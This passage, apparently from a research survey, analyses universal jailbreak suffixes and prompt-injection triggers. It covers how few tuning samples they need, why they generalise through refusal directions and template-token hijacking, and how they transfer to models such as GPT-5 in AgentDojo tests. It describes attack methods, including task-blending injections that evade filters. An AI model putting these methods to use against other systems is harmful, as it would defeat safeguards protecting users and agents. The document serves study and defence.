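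The best evidence for careful selection comes from the results across all ten of their target replies, which included a phishing message and a false security warning. Their method averaged 93.4%, compared with 86.2% for random selection, and it was ahead on every target. Some details make the 7-point advantage less certain. The random figure for the threatening message is supposedly an average but equals the best of the five random runs, which would make random selection look too good. The advantage may also be overstated, because results for four of the ten targets were lower in the preprint than in the ACL version. The preprint's average was 90.9% in its table and 90.3% in its text, and the individual results agree with the table.

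The choice of target reply can affect success far more than the selection of training samples. In the preprint, Huang and colleagues also ran the momentum search of Liu and colleagues on 50 prompts. In its longer version, success ranged from 4.3% for a reply about bomb-making to 99.2% for a racist statement. The curve for another reply may therefore have quite a different shape from the one for the threatening message.

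Training prompts can also be spread across many categories of harmful request or concentrated in a few. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) tried both with jailbreak suffixes, tuning one on 22 prompts from 22 different categories and another on five prompts from each of four categories. The suffixes generalised to categories not used in the search, so the training set does not need an example of every kind of request. Success rates were still generally higher on the tuning prompts than on the test prompts.

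### Comparing studies

Two jailbreak studies used similar numbers of samples and reported very different results. In *Towards Universal and Black-Box Query-Response Only Attack on LLMs with QROA*, Jawad, Chenik and Brunel (2024) searched for attack suffixes without access to the model's internal values. Their program, QROA, sent candidate suffixes to the model, scored the replies with a classifier for harmful content, and trained a small second model to predict which candidates were worth trying next. They tuned each universal suffix on 20 harmful requests and tested it on 50 others. The success rate on the new requests was 25% for Llama-2-7B, 44% for GPT-4o-mini, 68% for GPT-4-Turbo, 90% for Vicuna-7B and 92% for GPT-3.5.

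*LARGO* (Li, Wang and Mao, 2025) used batches of 10 requests. Its method adjusts the model's internal representation of a suffix, which can change in tiny steps, then has the model put the result into words. The suffixes read like ordinary prose. On 200 test requests, they succeeded 22.0% of the time on Llama-2-7B, 20.5% on Llama-2-13B and 20.0% on Phi-3, a small Microsoft model. GCG suffixes of the same length, tuned with the same batch size, succeeded between 5.5% and 9.5% of the time.

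Two other studies tuned prompt injections on 10 samples. *Auditing Prompt Injection Defenses Before They Reach Users* (2025) attacked a version of Llama-3-8B trained to resist injections. *FlipJev* attacked a model that makes yes-or-no decisions. It tuned one suffix for each of nine datasets, using 10 documents from each, to change the model's answer.

| Study | Tuning samples | Test cases | Model | What counts as success | Success |
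|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | 5 | 1,400 | Llama-2-7B | Exact reply | 81% |
| Huang and colleagues | 10 | 1,000 | Llama-2-7B | Exact reply | 46.4% |
| Huang and colleagues | 50 | 1,000 | Llama-2-7B | Exact reply | 92.6% |
| Zou and colleagues | 25 | 100 | Llama-2-7B | Attempt to comply | 84% |
| Jawad and colleagues (QROA) | 20 | 50 | Llama-2-7B | Harmful answer | 25% |
| Jawad and colleagues (QROA) | 20 | 50 | GPT-3.5 | Harmful answer | 92% |
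| Li and colleagues (LARGO) | 10 | 200 | Llama-2-7B | No refusal, and keywords from the request | 22% |
| *Auditing Prompt Injection Defenses* | 10 | 198 | Llama-3-8B with a defence | Reply begins with a fixed word | 75.3% |
| *FlipJev* | 10 per dataset | 264 | Yes-or-no decision model | Changed decision | 43% |

The table shows no relation between the number of samples and success. The number may still matter, because almost everything else also changes from row to row and could hide its effect.

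An exact reply is harder to obtain than general compliance because its probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before it. If a phrase makes each token of a 20-token reply 95% likely, the whole reply has a probability of only 36%. A jailbreak can succeed with many different harmful answers, so a wrong token need not matter. This is probably one reason why suffixes tuned on a single prompt almost never produced the exact reply on other prompts, while Ben-Tov and colleagues found that many jailbreak suffixes tuned on a single request work on others. Longer replies are also harder to obtain. When Huang and colleagues replaced their 20-token threat with one of 50 tokens, success fell from 92.6% to 80.2% and the search took about seven times as much computation.

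Exact replies nevertheless have some of the highest rates in the table. The attacker benefits from wanting the same reply to every prompt, because the search then has a single fixed target. The Alpaca prompts are also harmless, whereas a jailbreak starts with a request the model has learned to refuse.

Studies also define compliance differently, which affects the success rates they report. When Li and colleagues tuned a separate suffix for each request, the success rate on Llama-2-7B was 42% by their keyword check but 28% when GPT-4 re-scored the replies. In *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation*, 85% to 100% of replies to the tuning prompts avoided the usual refusal phrases, but only 35% to 65% counted as jailbreaks under HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful requests.

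The QROA figures need the most care. Jawad and colleagues write that they attacked each unseen request with a single query, but their table counts a request as a success if the suffix works in at least 20% of repeated attempts. Under that rule, a score of 92% could mean that anywhere from about 18% to 94% of individual attempts succeeded. When they turned off the random variation in the models' replies, which largely removes this problem, success on unseen requests was 80% for GPT-3.5, 60% for GPT-4-Turbo and 42% for GPT-4o-mini. The Llama-2 result is also odd, because 25% of 50 requests would be 12.5. Even if the figure is correct, testing so few requests gives it a margin of error of about 12 percentage points.

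Some of the test sets were not fully independent of the search. The LARGO algorithm checks each new suffix on the test requests and keeps the best one, which inflates its score somewhat. Huang and colleagues chose 50 prompts partly because that number gave the best test result for the threatening message, although their other nine targets averaged slightly higher results. Most of the test items behind Liu and colleagues' 81% came with instructions already used in tuning. The suffix in *Auditing Prompt Injection Defenses Before They Reach Users* did worse on 500 samples from a different dataset than on 198 from the dataset used in tuning.

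The quality of the search can matter more than the number and variety of samples. In the same audit, ordinary GCG scored 0% with the same 10 samples and as many steps as the successful method. The successful method differed by searching against successive versions of the model saved during its defensive training, which normally only the developer has. If the researchers had tried only ordinary GCG, they might have concluded that 10 samples were not enough to beat the defence.

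Most of the table describes models from 2023 and 2024, so it is weak evidence of how well current commercial models resist. The most recent entry, *FlipJev* (2026), studies a specialised kind of model, and each suffix had to work only on documents from one dataset. Training on 10 documents was enough to change 114 of 264 decisions on unseen documents (43%, with a 95% confidence interval of 37% to 49%). A neutral note in place of the suffix changed none. On one dataset, the shared suffix changed the decision on 63% of unseen documents, while searches that targeted each document separately succeeded on only 5%.

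## Why so few samples can be enough

A calculation from learning theory shows why it is surprising that five samples, or even one, can produce a phrase that works widely. Take a phrase of 150 tokens, about a paragraph, from a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, the size Llama-2 uses. There are 32,000 to the power of 150 possible phrases, and the natural logarithm of that number is about 1,556. Suppose the search tunes the phrase on N independent samples. Under a standard result called the finite-class bound, with probability at least 1 − δ, no phrase's true success rate falls below its rate on the samples by more than

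$$\sqrt{\frac{1556+\ln(1/\delta)}{2N}}$$

With δ at 5% and N at 5, the bound is about 12.5. A success rate can't fall by more than 1, so this bound guarantees nothing. Lowering it to 0.1 would take about 78,000 independent samples. Even a 20-token phrase would need about 10,500.

A search tries only a tiny fraction of the possible phrases, but the calculation must still count all of them, because the search uses the samples to decide which phrases to try. Even without a search, good results on five samples can't guarantee that a phrase works more widely, because the formula still allows a gap of about 0.55 for a single phrase fixed in advance.

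Phrases tuned on a few samples often work on new inputs even when the bound guarantees nothing. The bound covers the worst case, in which each phrase might work on a random set of inputs that have nothing in common. For real phrases, then, success on one input must make success on others much more likely. General learning theory doesn't explain why, so the explanation has to come from the structure of the model.

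### Directions shared across inputs

This puzzle first arose in attacks on image classifiers. According to the survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018), Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues limited their universal perturbations to 4% of the images' size, as measured by a norm. Adding one such perturbation still changed the predicted class of around 80% or more of the images.

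Khrulkov and Oseledets then found a way to construct such perturbations from very few images, which they describe in *Art of singular vectors and universal adversarial perturbations* (2017). They attacked a layer inside the network instead of its final answer. If ε is a small change to an image x, the values at layer i change by approximately J(x)ε, where J(x) is the Jacobian, a matrix that records how sensitive the layer is to each pixel. As *Sparse and Transferable Universal Singular Vectors Attack* (2024) explains, the method averages over a batch of images to find a single ε that disturbs the layer as much as possible:

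$$\max_{\|\varepsilon\|_p=1}\;\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\big\|J_i(x_n)\,\varepsilon\big\|_q^q$$

The numbers p and q set how the method measures the sizes of the change and the disturbance. The solution is a generalised singular vector, the direction that the layer stretches most.

Tuned on 64 images, the method changed the predicted class of more than 40% of 50,000 test images on every network that Khrulkov and Oseledets tried. With 16 images, it changed 56% of predictions in one experiment, and larger batches made little difference. The test images came from 1,000 classes, of which 64 tuning images could cover at most 64. The explanation is incomplete because the directions that a layer stretched most were not always the ones that fooled the network most.

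Some methods need no data. The 2018 survey describes one such image attack by Mopuri and colleagues, and Subhash and colleagues mention another method, MINIMAL, for finding universal triggers in text.

These results make sense if a network responds to different inputs in partly the same way. In a simple model, the best change for input x is w + u, where w is common to all inputs and u is peculiar to x. Averaging over N inputs leaves w unchanged, while the peculiar parts mostly cancel if they point in unrelated directions. If each u is r times as long as w, the cosine of the angle between the average and w is

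$$\cos\theta=\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+r^2/N}}$$

A cosine of 1 means the search found the shared direction exactly, and a cosine near 0 means it found almost none of it.

| Samples | r = 1 | r = 3 | r = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.71 | 0.32 | 0.10 |
| 5 | 0.91 | 0.60 | 0.22 |
| 16 | 0.97 | 0.80 | 0.37 |
| 50 | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.58 |

The number of possible phrases does not appear in this formula. The number of samples needed depends on how large the shared part is compared with the peculiar part. If they are the same size, five samples are nearly as good as fifty, but if the shared part is ten times smaller, even fifty are too few. The model also fits the poor result that Huang and colleagues got from 50 versions of one health question. Near-copies have nearly the same u, so averaging can't cancel it.

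### Refusal as a direction

A language model represents each token as a long list of numbers called activations. Arditi and colleagues computed a "refusal direction" by subtracting a model's average activations on harmless requests from its average on harmful ones. Subtracting this direction from the activations made the model refuse harmful requests less often, and adding it made the model refuse harmless ones. If many refusals depend on the same direction, a suffix that shifts activations the opposite way should make many of them less likely, even if the suffix was found using only one request.

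Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, tested this idea on four open models. They ran GCG 100 times for each of 100 harmful requests, which gave them 10,000 suffixes per model. They then tried each suffix on the 99 other requests and measured its push, the amount by which it moved the activations away from refusal:

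$$\text{push}=\langle a_{\text{request}},v\rangle-\langle a_{\text{request+suffix}},v\rangle$$

Here v is the refusal direction, and a is the activations at the end of the input, without and with the suffix. A statistical model related success to this push, to how strongly the request alone pointed towards refusal, and to how far the suffix moved the activations in other directions. A separate analysis related success to how similar the new request was to the one used in tuning.

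| Model | Increase in the odds of success per standard deviation of push | Variation explained by the three activation measures | Variation explained by similarity of requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 21 times | 69% | 5% |
| Vicuna-13B | 31 times | 50% | 0% |
| Llama-2-7B | 37 times | 59% | 4% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 3 times | 19% | 1% |

Push had the largest effect on every model except Vicuna, where the request's own alignment with refusal mattered more. Similarity between requests explained almost nothing. Some suffixes even failed on the request used to tune them but succeeded on others, which would be strange if each suffix depended on peculiarities of the request it was tuned on.

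These are correlations, so Ball and colleagues also changed the search on Llama-3.2 to reward push directly. At the best of six reward strengths, successes rose from 552 to 855 out of 40,000 trials (1.4% to 2.1%). Rewarding push too heavily reduced successes to 373. Push therefore seems to be a cause of success, but the improvement was small in absolute terms, and choosing the best of six results somewhat overstates it.

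Shared directions also exist for behaviour unrelated to refusal. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* constructed a direction for answering in German, then searched for a suffix to reproduce the effect of adding this direction to the activations. After tuning on 20 English prompts, the suffix produced German replies to 73% of 30 new prompts on Gemma-2-2B, 80% on Qwen3-1.7B and 97% on Llama-3.2-3B. Adding the direction itself gave 90% on Gemma-2-2B, so the fixed suffix recovered most of the effect without access to the model's activations during the reply.

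### How a suffix takes over the start of a reply

Ben-Tov and colleagues traced how suffixes act inside the model. They ran 300 GCG searches on Gemma-2-2B, each on a single harmful request, and included intermediate suffixes from those searches, for a total of 1,200. Suffixes from the same search are related, so they provide less independent evidence than 1,200 separate searches would.

The researchers tried the suffixes on 741 harmful requests, for a total of nearly 900,000 prompts. A classifier graded each reply from 0 to 1, and 0.65 or higher counted as a success. A suffix's universality score is the share of requests on which it succeeded. Most suffixes scored above 2%, or about 15 requests, and the strongest scored between 20% and 60%. One sample was therefore enough to produce some general phrases, but most were far from universal.

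The explanation involves the chat template, the markers that an application adds around the user's text. A few template tokens always come between the end of that text and the start of the reply. Information moves between token positions only through attention, so researchers can block one connection at a time to see which ones matter.

When Ben-Tov and colleagues blocked attention from the suffix to these final template tokens in 1,000 successful attacks, the attacks almost always failed. Blocking other routes from the suffix stopped them only occasionally. The suffix also did more than make the model begin with a compliant phrase such as "Sure". The researchers tested this by writing a compliant opening for the model and blocking the route to the template tokens again. For most suffixes, more than 60% of the attacks still failed.

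In a second test, which worked in the other direction, the researchers took 300 pairs of attacks, each with one failed and one successful attack on the same request. They copied the attention output at the final template tokens from the successful attack into the failed one, which made most of the failed attacks succeed. What happens at these few tokens is thus necessary for nearly all the attacks and sufficient for most of them.

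To measure how far the suffix controls these tokens, Ben-Tov and colleagues used a dominance score:

$$D_T=\frac{\langle y_T,\,y\rangle}{\|y\|^2}$$

In this formula, y is attention's total contribution to the last template token at a given layer, and y_T is the part that comes from a group of tokens T, such as the suffix. The scores of all the tokens add up to 1. GCG suffixes were more than 1.5 times as dominant as other suffixes of similar length, including random words, formatting instructions and hand-written jailbreaks. In successful attacks, the harmful request's contribution nearly disappeared in the upper layers. The researchers call this effect hijacking.

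Hijacking helps explain why one sample can be enough. The template tokens are the same in every conversation, and a strong suffix suppresses most of what the request would contribute to them. The model is therefore in a similar state just before it replies to any request, so a suffix tuned on one request is tuned under much the same conditions as apply to others. The model can still give a relevant answer because it can attend to the request directly as it writes.

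The more universal a suffix was, the more strongly it hijacked. Across 350 suffixes on Gemma-2-2B, the rank correlation between universality and hijacking was 0.55 (95% confidence interval 0.47 to 0.62), and across 100 suffixes on Qwen2.5-1.5B it was 0.62. The relationship held when the researchers measured hijacking on a single request or only in attacks that had failed. The researchers describe hijacking as an essential property of highly universal suffixes, but a correlation of 0.55 accounts for only about 30% of the variation in rank, so other properties must matter too.

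Better evidence comes from changing the search so that it rewards hijacking, while still tuning each suffix on one request. The average universality score rose from 11.2% to 20.9% on Gemma-2-2B, from 2.1% to 9.5% on Llama-3.1-8B, and from 35.1% to 38.6% on Qwen2.5-1.5B. Even with the ordinary search, about a third of the one-request suffixes on Qwen2.5 and Llama-3.1 did better than a suffix tuned on ten requests together, although none did on Gemma-2. Adding samples is therefore not the only way to make a phrase general.

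### Suppressing the mechanism

The same finding suggests a defence. Ben-Tov and colleagues ranked the contributions from the user's text to the final template tokens by attention score and reduced the top 1% to a tenth of their strength. The method requires no training, and defenders can use it without knowing which part of the input is the attack.

The defence was tested on 1,500 prompts per model, chosen so that 60% of the attacks succeeded without it. Harm to ordinary use was measured as the drop in score on AlpacaEval, which judges the quality of replies, and MMLU, a multiple-choice test.

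| Model | Attack success with the defence | Change on AlpacaEval | Change on MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 9.3% | −2.2 points | −1.0 point |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 16.3% | −0.9 points | −0.6 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 23.7% | −1.6 points | −0.6 points |

The downside is small for such a large reduction, but many attacks still succeed. The researchers tuned the suffixes on the undefended models. An adaptive attacker could tune a suffix with the suppression in place, perhaps spreading its influence over many weaker contributions, and the results don't show how well the defence would work against that. Only someone who runs the model can use this defence, because it changes the model's internal calculations. A company that rents a model through an ordinary commercial interface would have to rely on the provider to install it.

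### Whether more tuning makes a phrase less general

A result in an appendix to *AnchorRep* at first seems to show that too much tuning makes suffixes less general. *AnchorRep* tested 15 suffixes, each tuned on one request, on 29 other requests to Mistral-7B. On average, the suffixes succeeded 51.3% of the time. The most universal one succeeded on 27 of the 29 requests (93.1%), although its search had ended with a loss of 2.04, near the top of the range from 0.25 to 2.59, which made it one of the worst solutions by the search's own measure. This fits the paper's overfitting hypothesis.

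A second experiment in the same appendix weakens that explanation. The researchers stopped searches after different numbers of steps and tried the resulting suffixes on eight new requests. Success was about 30% after 10 steps and 36% after 500, so further tuning helped slightly. The paper is also inconsistent about the first experiment. Its main text says that success varied little with the loss, but the appendix reports a 25-percentage-point gap between high-loss and low-loss suffixes. That gap is based on only 15 suffixes from five source models, so it could easily be due to something other than the amount of tuning.

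The loss may be a poor measure of how useful a suffix is. It measures how likely the model is to begin with one particular sentence, but an attack succeeds if the model complies in any words. A suffix could make the model comply with many requests while leaving that exact sentence unlikely.

The clearest finding is that the suffixes generalize early, since ten steps gave most of the success that 500 gave. Some of the 30% success rate may come from requests that Mistral-7B would have answered without a suffix, because it was the most vulnerable model in the study. Using a suffix on the same subject it was tuned on also mattered little. Suffixes tuned on cybercrime requests succeeded on 48% of other cybercrime requests but on 79% of requests in a broader category of illegal acts. Ball and colleagues also found that the similarity of the requests hardly affects transfer.

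### Training or architecture

One of two broad explanations for this weakness is that language models' safety training is too shallow. Ben-Tov and colleagues cite earlier work by Qi and colleagues, who found that this training mainly affects the first few tokens of a reply. A suffix would then only have to change how the reply begins, which fits the finding that its effect passes through the tokens just before the reply.

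Differences between models support this explanation. The average universality of one-request suffixes was 35.1% on Qwen2.5-1.5B but 2.1% on Llama-3.1-8B, although both models use the same basic design, the transformer. Size alone does not explain such differences. Llama-3.2-1B was the smallest of the four models that Ball and colleagues studied, yet suffixes transferred less widely on it than on the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model. Further training can also make a model more resistant, as *AnchorRep* showed by cutting the attack success rate on Mistral-7B from 51.3% to 1.8%.

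The other explanation is that universal attacks follow from how neural networks work in general. They succeed against models with no safety training, such as image classifiers and the text classifiers that Wallace and colleagues attacked in 2019. The German suffix did not have to overcome a refusal either. Universal attacks also succeed against networks without an attention mechanism, such as VGG-19, one of the networks that Khrulkov and Oseledets fooled.

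Subhash and colleagues proposed a geometric account of this kind in 2023. They studied GPT-2, which was not trained to refuse, with a trigger that Wallace and colleagues had found for producing racist text. They compared the model's internal representation of the trigger with its representations of nine groups of sentences. The trigger was closest to the racist text used as the target in the search and to other racist text not used in it. They suggested that the model treats a string that looks meaningless to people as if it were meaningful text on that subject, and continues it.

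Their evidence is suggestive but limited. They compressed the representations into fewer dimensions before comparing them, and they warn that this may give an incomplete picture. Triggers about vaccination and a flat Earth had representations close to those of text on both sides of those arguments, and sometimes produced text that contradicted what the attacker wanted. A trigger may therefore convey a subject more reliably than an opinion about it.

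Subhash and colleagues also tested whether triggers attract unusual amounts of attention in a sentiment classifier, and found no conclusive evidence that they do. This does not directly contradict the later hijacking result, because Subhash and colleagues examined attention weights across the input, while Ben-Tov and colleagues studied chat models and measured how much information attention carried to particular tokens. Still, the differing results are a reason not to assume that hijacking explains every universal phrase.

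The two explanations are compatible. General properties of neural networks probably explain why universal phrases exist, while training explains much of the difference in how well they work on particular models. If so, better training can greatly reduce success rates but is unlikely to eliminate universal phrases. Some attacks succeeded against even the most resistant model in the competition run by Dziemian and colleagues.

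### Compliance and exact sentences

In the experiment by Huang and colleagues, suffixes tuned on one prompt worked on only 0.6% of other prompts, far less often than jailbreak suffixes tuned on one request. The two results are compatible because the suffixes in Huang's experiment had to make the model produce one exact sentence.

An attack phrase has to determine far more of the model's output to produce an exact sentence than to get general compliance. Choosing between refusal and compliance takes one bit of information, the amount in a single yes-or-no answer. Specifying a 20-token sentence from a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens takes up to 300 bits, though fewer in practice because ordinary sentences are partly predictable.

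In the simple model of shared directions, r would be small for compliance and large for an exact sentence. One sample can then be enough to get compliance, while getting an exact sentence takes many varied samples. This matches the steep rise in exact replies between 10 and 50 varied prompts, but only qualitatively, because nobody has measured r for either aim.

Many prompt injections are probably closer to general compliance, because the payload states the harmful command in ordinary language and the tuned trigger only has to make the model follow it. Attacks on agents often take this form, which is one reason to expect that a few training tasks could be enough to tune the trigger.

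The hijacking experiments did not test this directly, because they used jailbreaks with the suffix right next to the final template tokens. An injected phrase may sit in the middle of a long email or web page, thousands of tokens before the reply. It also has to displace the user's request, which a jailbreak leaves in place for the model to answer.

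## Phrases that carry over to new tasks but not to new models

Hofer and colleagues found that universal phrases tuned for one model often worked on new tasks for that model, but phrases tuned on small models almost never worked on GPT-5. They ran their tests in AgentDojo. To succeed, a phrase injected into an agent's inbox has to make the model abandon the user's task and call a tool for the attacker. From each of AgentDojo's four domains (office work, banking, travel and Slack), they took five user tasks and four attacker goals and paired every task with every goal, for a total of 80 combinations. They attacked two small open models, Qwen3-4B and Google's Gemma3-4B, as well as GPT-5, which they chose to represent the most advanced models of the time.

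### Why an agent is harder to hijack

An attack counts only if the agent calls the right tool with the right arguments, sometimes over several steps, whereas many different answers count as a successful jailbreak. Hofer and colleagues note that jailbreak papers often report success rates above 80%, while their own best result was 45.2%, on Qwen3-4B.

In their data, agents also often seemed to comply without completing the action. One of their search methods used a judge model to score the agent's first response for progress towards the attacker's goal. When the judge predicted success, Qwen3-4B completed the action 52.3% of the time and GPT-5 did so 29.4% of the time. The judge was instructed to reward partial progress, which explains part of the gap between predicted and actual success, but a test that stopped at the first response would still have greatly overstated the danger.

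Gradient-guided search needs a target output. In a small test on Qwen3-4B, attacks succeeded about 13% of the time when the target was a sentence in which the agent agreed to act, and about 5% of the time when it was the exact tool call. A tool call is a long piece of code that one wrong character can break, but once the model has agreed to act, it can usually write the code itself.

An attack can also fail because the agent is not capable enough to carry out the attacker's commands. This may partly explain why Gemma3-4B resisted better than Qwen3-4B, since Gemma3-4B also completed fewer of the users' own tasks.

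### Gradients against a model that writes attacks

Hofer and colleagues compared GCG with Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP), a black-box method in which one language model writes attacks on another. The attacker model drafts several injections, the target agent responds to each, and the judge scores the responses. TAP keeps the highest-scoring drafts, and the attacker model revises them based on what the agent did.

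The table gives the share of trials in which the agent carried out the attacker's action. Outsiders can't compute GPT-5's gradients, so the GCG figures for GPT-5 come from strings tuned on the open models.

| Search method | Qwen3-4B, one task | Qwen3-4B, universal | GPT-5, one task | GPT-5, universal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 23.0% | 24.1% | under 1% | under 1% |
| TAP, GPT-5 as attacker | 44.6% | 45.2% | 4.5% | 4.7% |
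| TAP, GPT-5-mini as attacker | 36.6% | 10.7% | 2.8% | 0.4% |

Hofer and colleagues conclude that the meaning of an injection matters more than its exact tokens. An attacker model can try a whole new argument in one step, while GCG changes single tokens and easily gets stuck. In their test, random token swaps did at least as well as gradient-guided ones, which fits this explanation.

In the last row of the table, however, where the weaker GPT-5-mini is the attacker, universal TAP did less than half as well as universal GCG on Qwen3-4B. TAP's advantage therefore depends on having a strong model to write the attacks, especially when one text must work on many tasks. Hofer and colleagues suggest that the weaker attacker settles on solutions too narrow to generalise.

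Safety training in the attacker model also hinders attacks. In early tests with GPT-5-mini, about 47% of the outputs were empty or refusals, and some outputs included a warning to the target that the text was a malicious injection. The figure fell to about 23% after the researchers changed the instructions and the scoring, so an attacker can often, but not always, get help from a commercial model.

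Success also varied by domain. On Qwen3-4B, TAP attacks written for a single task succeeded about 67% of the time in Slack. A plain command with no tuned text succeeded about 25% of the time in Slack, about 20% in banking, and almost never in office work and travel.

### Tuning on 18 combinations

Hofer and colleagues tuned their universal attacks on 18 samples, which paired three user tasks with two attacker goals in each of three domains. They left travel out of the tuning so they could test the phrases in an unfamiliar domain. The trigger they tuned stayed fixed around a command that changed with the attacker's goal, so a successful phrase was universal across both user instructions and attacker goals.

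The 18 samples contain only nine user tasks and six goals, so they are less varied than 18 unrelated examples would be. The experiment didn't test whether fewer would have been enough.

On Qwen3-4B, the TAP phrases lost little of their effectiveness on new tasks, even in travel, where a plain command almost always failed. Their success rate in travel averaged about 21% across Qwen3-4B and GPT-5, and it was zero on GPT-5, so it must have been about 42% on Qwen3-4B. GCG phrases lost more of their effectiveness on new tasks, which suggests that they had fitted details of the tuning samples.

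On GPT-5, by contrast, TAP phrases did at least as well on new combinations of task and goal within the three familiar domains, but they never succeeded in the travel domain. Hofer and colleagues interpret this as overfitting to the familiar domains, which is plausible but rests on only 20 combinations and four phrases. GPT-5 may also be harder to hijack in travel whatever the attack, in which case phrases tuned on travel tasks would have failed too.

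The familiar domains are a fairly small test of new tasks. If the tuning tasks all came from the main set, as the paper's categories suggest, only 12 of the 80 combinations paired a new user task with a new goal in a familiar domain. Another 30 had either a familiar user task or a familiar goal, and 18 were the tuning samples.

Hofer and colleagues think phrases can work on new tasks partly because the agent's context supplies details such as tool names and file identifiers. The tuned text only has to make the model carry out the command, and this differs little between banking and email tasks.

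GPT-5 receives the same tool descriptions as Qwen3-4B and is better at using them, so a lack of details can't explain why the strings fail on GPT-5. More likely, text that makes one model accept a command doesn't have the same effect on another.

The successful TAP attacks support this. On Qwen3-4B, crude claims of authority often worked at the first attempt. GPT-5 tended to ignore such claims and continue with the user's task, or to ask a clarifying question, which usually defeated the attack. The injections that succeeded on GPT-5 looked like part of the user's task, for example ordinary content in a document the user had asked about. Such text is harder for a filter to recognise because it resembles what the agent is supposed to read.

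### How 5% becomes 30%

The two results for universal TAP on GPT-5 seem to conflict. It succeeded in 4.7% of trials but on 30% of combinations over four attempts. If each attempt succeeds 4.7% of the time on average, four attempts can succeed on at most 18.8% of combinations, even if no combination succeeds twice.

This is because an "attempt" here is a whole search, not one exposure to the phrase. The researchers ran four independent searches and tested each resulting phrase six times on every combination, because an agent's responses can vary. That gave 24 trials per combination. The 4.7% is the share of all 1,920 trials that succeeded, or about 90. The 30% is the share of combinations with at least one success, or 24 out of 80, and it is consistent with 4.7% only if all 24 trials per combination count.

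If every combination had been equally vulnerable and the trials independent, about 68% of combinations would have had at least one success in 24 trials. The measured figure was 30%, so the successes were concentrated, averaging nearly four on each vulnerable combination. Successes were even more concentrated for attacks tuned to a single task. These attacks had almost the same overall success rate, 4.5%, but succeeded on only about 14% of combinations, averaging nearly eight successes on each.

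An attacker who plants one phrase that an agent reads once should expect a rate closer to 5%. The 30% rate applies to an attacker with four phrases and repeated chances to use them, such as someone who can send many emails to the same assistant. Defenders can also use the 30% rate to see how many kinds of task are exposed at all.

### Strings from a small model on larger ones

Hofer and colleagues took GCG strings tuned on Qwen3-4B and tried them on seven other models without further tuning. They used 20 combinations of task and goal and kept only strings that had succeeded at least once on Qwen3-4B, so the success rates in the first row are higher than in the main experiment.

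| Model attacked | Strings tuned for one task | Universal strings |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (used for tuning) | 61.3% | 47.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 24.7% | 36.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 24.4% | 29.6% |
| Qwen3-235B, reasoning version | 21.7% | 22.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.9% | 7.7% |
| GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 | below 2% | below 2% |

The strings still worked more than a fifth of the time on the largest Qwen models, which have almost 60 times as many parameters as the one used for tuning, so size alone can't explain the pattern. The models in a family share much of their design and training, and this similarity seems to matter more than the difference in size.

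Within the Qwen family, universal strings kept more of their effect than single-task strings did. On Qwen3-32B, they retained about three quarters of their original success rate, compared with two fifths for single-task strings. A string that works on many tasks may also depend less on the peculiarities of one model. But choosing strings that had already succeeded probably inflated the original rate more for single-task strings, so the true difference may be smaller.

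These rates also include attacks that would have succeeded with the plain command alone. On Qwen3-4B, the plain command accounted for a substantial share of the successes in Slack and banking. The tuned text may therefore account for less of the success on the larger Qwen models than it appears to from the table.

The paper's general claim that attacks tuned on small open models don't transfer to GPT-5 is broader than this test supports. The researchers tried only the GCG strings on other models, not the injections that an attacker model had written for Qwen3-4B. Crude authority claims failed on GPT-5, which suggests that many of these injections would fail too, but nobody measured the rate. All the strings in the detailed test were also tuned on a single model, and Hofer and colleagues acknowledge that tuning on several at once might give better results.

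### The 2023 claim and its re-test

Zou and colleagues obtained their 2023 transfer results by tuning jailbreak suffixes on two or three open models at once, mainly versions of Vicuna. In their introduction, they report success rates of up to 84% for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and 66% for Google's PaLM-2, although the rate for GPT-4 alone was far lower.

Zou and colleagues suggested that the suffixes worked well on OpenAI's models because Vicuna's developers had trained it on ChatGPT's output. If so, these results resemble the ones within the Qwen family, since Vicuna and ChatGPT were related through training even though different organisations built them.

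Meade and colleagues retested the claim in 2024 on 13 open models. They tuned three suffixes on each of three sets of models that Zou and colleagues had used, and measured how much each suffix raised the rate of harmful replies above the rate without it. They used the same requests for tuning and testing, so only the model changed. They also replaced the original check for refusal phrases with Llama Guard, a model trained to recognise harmful content.

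Some suffixes carried over to MPT-7B-Chat and Guanaco-7B, but the average increase was zero on Llama-2-7B, Gemma-7B and one version of Starling-7B. Meade and colleagues reproduced the success on GPT-3.5 but found little transfer to GPT-4. They dispute the general claim that suffixes transfer, since suffixes that work on a few models may fail on most others. They don't regard their results as contradicting the earlier experiments.

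The models that resisted best had gone through preference optimisation, which trains a model on comparisons between better and worse replies. Models trained only to imitate good replies were much easier to attack, even when they seemed safe. Meade and colleagues trained one such model on the replies of Llama-2-7B-Chat. It learned to refuse like Llama-2, giving harmful answers to only 0.2% of the requests in five safety tests when no suffix was added. But it was less robust than Llama-2, and a search found a working suffix within its first few steps.

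Meade and colleagues also tuned suffixes directly on the resistant models, and these didn't transfer reliably either. Suffixes tuned on the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama-2 failed on the 13-billion version, and vice versa. This is limited evidence about transfer, because many of the suffixes hardly worked on the model they were tuned on. On Llama-2-13B, they raised the harmful-reply rate by an average of only 4 points, so there was little effect to transfer. Each search also had a 24-hour limit, and some might have succeeded with more time.

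Meade and colleagues could not tune a phrase on Gemma or Starling together with Llama-2 because the models split text into different tokens. An attacker using this method can combine only models with the same vocabulary, which are often closely related.

### What predicts transfer between models

Ball and colleagues help explain why transfer is so uneven. They tested suffixes on new requests to the same model, and also tried suffixes from Llama-3.2-1B on Qwen-2.5-3B and vice versa. Suffixes tuned on Llama, the more resistant model, worked on Qwen more often than Qwen's suffixes worked on Llama.

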